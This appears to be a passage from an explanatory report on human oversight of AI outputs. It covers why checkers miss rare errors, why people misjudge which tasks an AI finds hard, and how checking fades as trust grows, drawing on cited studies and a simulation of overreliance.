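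A calibration set with many errors will therefore make a human checker look too good. Suppose a clerk at the electricity company never raises a false alarm and catches 85% of the errors in a set where half the bills are wrong, but only 70% in daily work. If the AI errs on 10% of bills, the clerk will flag 7%, and dividing by 85% gives an estimated error rate of 8.2%. If the AI's error rate then falls to 2% and the clerk's detection rate drops to 50%, the clerk will flag 1% of bills, a sevenfold fall in the flag rate when the error rate fell only fivefold.

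Checkers also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays and gave them no feedback. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in 50% for another 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

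Most of the remedies tried have been disappointing. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback did increase detection afterwards, but they also increased false alarms.

These numbers may not carry over to checking an AI's text or code, where an error may be a false claim instead of an object in a picture. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues each kept the share of AI errors fixed at around a quarter, so they can't show how detection changes as an AI improves. But the effect appears consistently in other work, including studies of airport screeners, so detection rates measured with many planted errors probably overestimate how often people would catch a reliable AI's errors.

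### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People also have to decide what an error on one task implies about other tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that tasks they find hard are also hard for an AI. In their set of 414 school maths problems, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and people solved 67%. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard than on the easier ones.

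The participants were 911 people paid to predict the AI's success accurately. For every 10-point drop in people's success rate on a problem, participants' belief that the AI would solve it fell by about 3 points. After seeing the AI's result on one other problem, they lowered their expectations more if it had failed a problem that was easy for people, and raised them more if it had solved one that was hard for people. In terms of Gans's reliability map, they misjudged which tasks are similar for the AI, as the electricity company did with its solar bills.

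Another experiment gave 117 people much more feedback. They made 60 choices between a human and an AI, 30 on problems where humans succeeded 78% of the time and 30 on problems where humans succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both types. After each choice, participants saw only whether the one they had picked succeeded, so their feedback had the same gap as in the abstention trap. They then chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the AI only the problems that were hard for humans.

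| Presentation of the AI | Made the best choice | Used the AI for both types |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like, with a name and typed-out answers | 55% | 34% |
| Neutral "black box" | 73% | 15% |

Noise could explain some of these mistakes. If a person gave half of the 30 easier problems to the AI and half to the human, the difference between their observed success rates would have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, larger than the true gap of 12. The AI would wrongly appear better nearly a quarter of the time. But noise doesn't explain why the mistake was so much more common with the human-like presentation. People who saw it were apparently more likely to think that an AI that was better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

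How humanlike an error looks also affects whether people want to use an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers from a parenting chatbot, none of which answered the question. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw equally useless but stranger ones. Afterwards, 49% of the first group wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. An overseer who only counted errors would have treated the two sets of answers the same.

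Anthis and colleagues found no clear sign that errors on easy tasks put people off AI more than errors on hard tasks did. But in a supplementary questionnaire, people's expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on easy tasks. The effect probably exists but varies with the task and how researchers measure it.

### How checking fades

In Trattner's model, people check an AI less as it seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and more if they are confident in their own judgement. If the task is impossible without checking, they always check. Earlier studies support the directions of these effects. In one, people who had seen an automated aid fail checked its advice more than people who had only heard that it could fail. The model also predicts that people who practise with an AI that never seems to err will later be worse at judging claims alone, because they have checked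 less. Trattner proposes experiments to test this.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave similar reasons for how much they checked, including the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Checking a trusted AI less on unimportant work is often sensible, but it slows learning about the AI's error rate. Someone who cuts their checking from half of the outputs to a tenth will take five times as long to notice that an update has made the AI worse.

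Beliefs can also become biased if people count unchecked answers as evidence. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds this into a computer simulation with no human participants, in which 400 simulated users repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. A check reveals how good the answer was. Accepting an answer unchecked gives a noisier signal that makes the AI look better than it is, because some wrong answers pass for right ones.

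In a simplified version with invented numbers, the AI errs 10% of the time, users notice half of the errors in answers they don't check, and each unchecked answer counts 0.3 times as much as a checked one. The table shows the error rate users eventually believe.

| Share of outputs checked | Believed error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 5.2% |

As users lower their estimate of the AI's error rate, checking seems less worthwhile, so they check less and their estimate falls further. An ideal Bayesian would know that unchecked answers look better than they are and would correct for this.

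Biswas finds in a simulation that users can make each other's overreliance on AI much worse. The simulation measures overreliance by how often users accept bad answers unchecked, counting a partly right answer as half a mistake. Letting users learn from each other's results made their beliefs more alike but left average overreliance at about 0.30. When seeing others skip checks also made skipping more attractive, overreliance rose to about 0.51. Making other users' checks visible brought it back down. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and only an experiment could show whether a real workplace behaves this way.

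The usual way to avoid the bias is to estimate the error rate only from randomly chosen checks. An overseer who fixes the number of these checks in advance can keep learning at the same speed.
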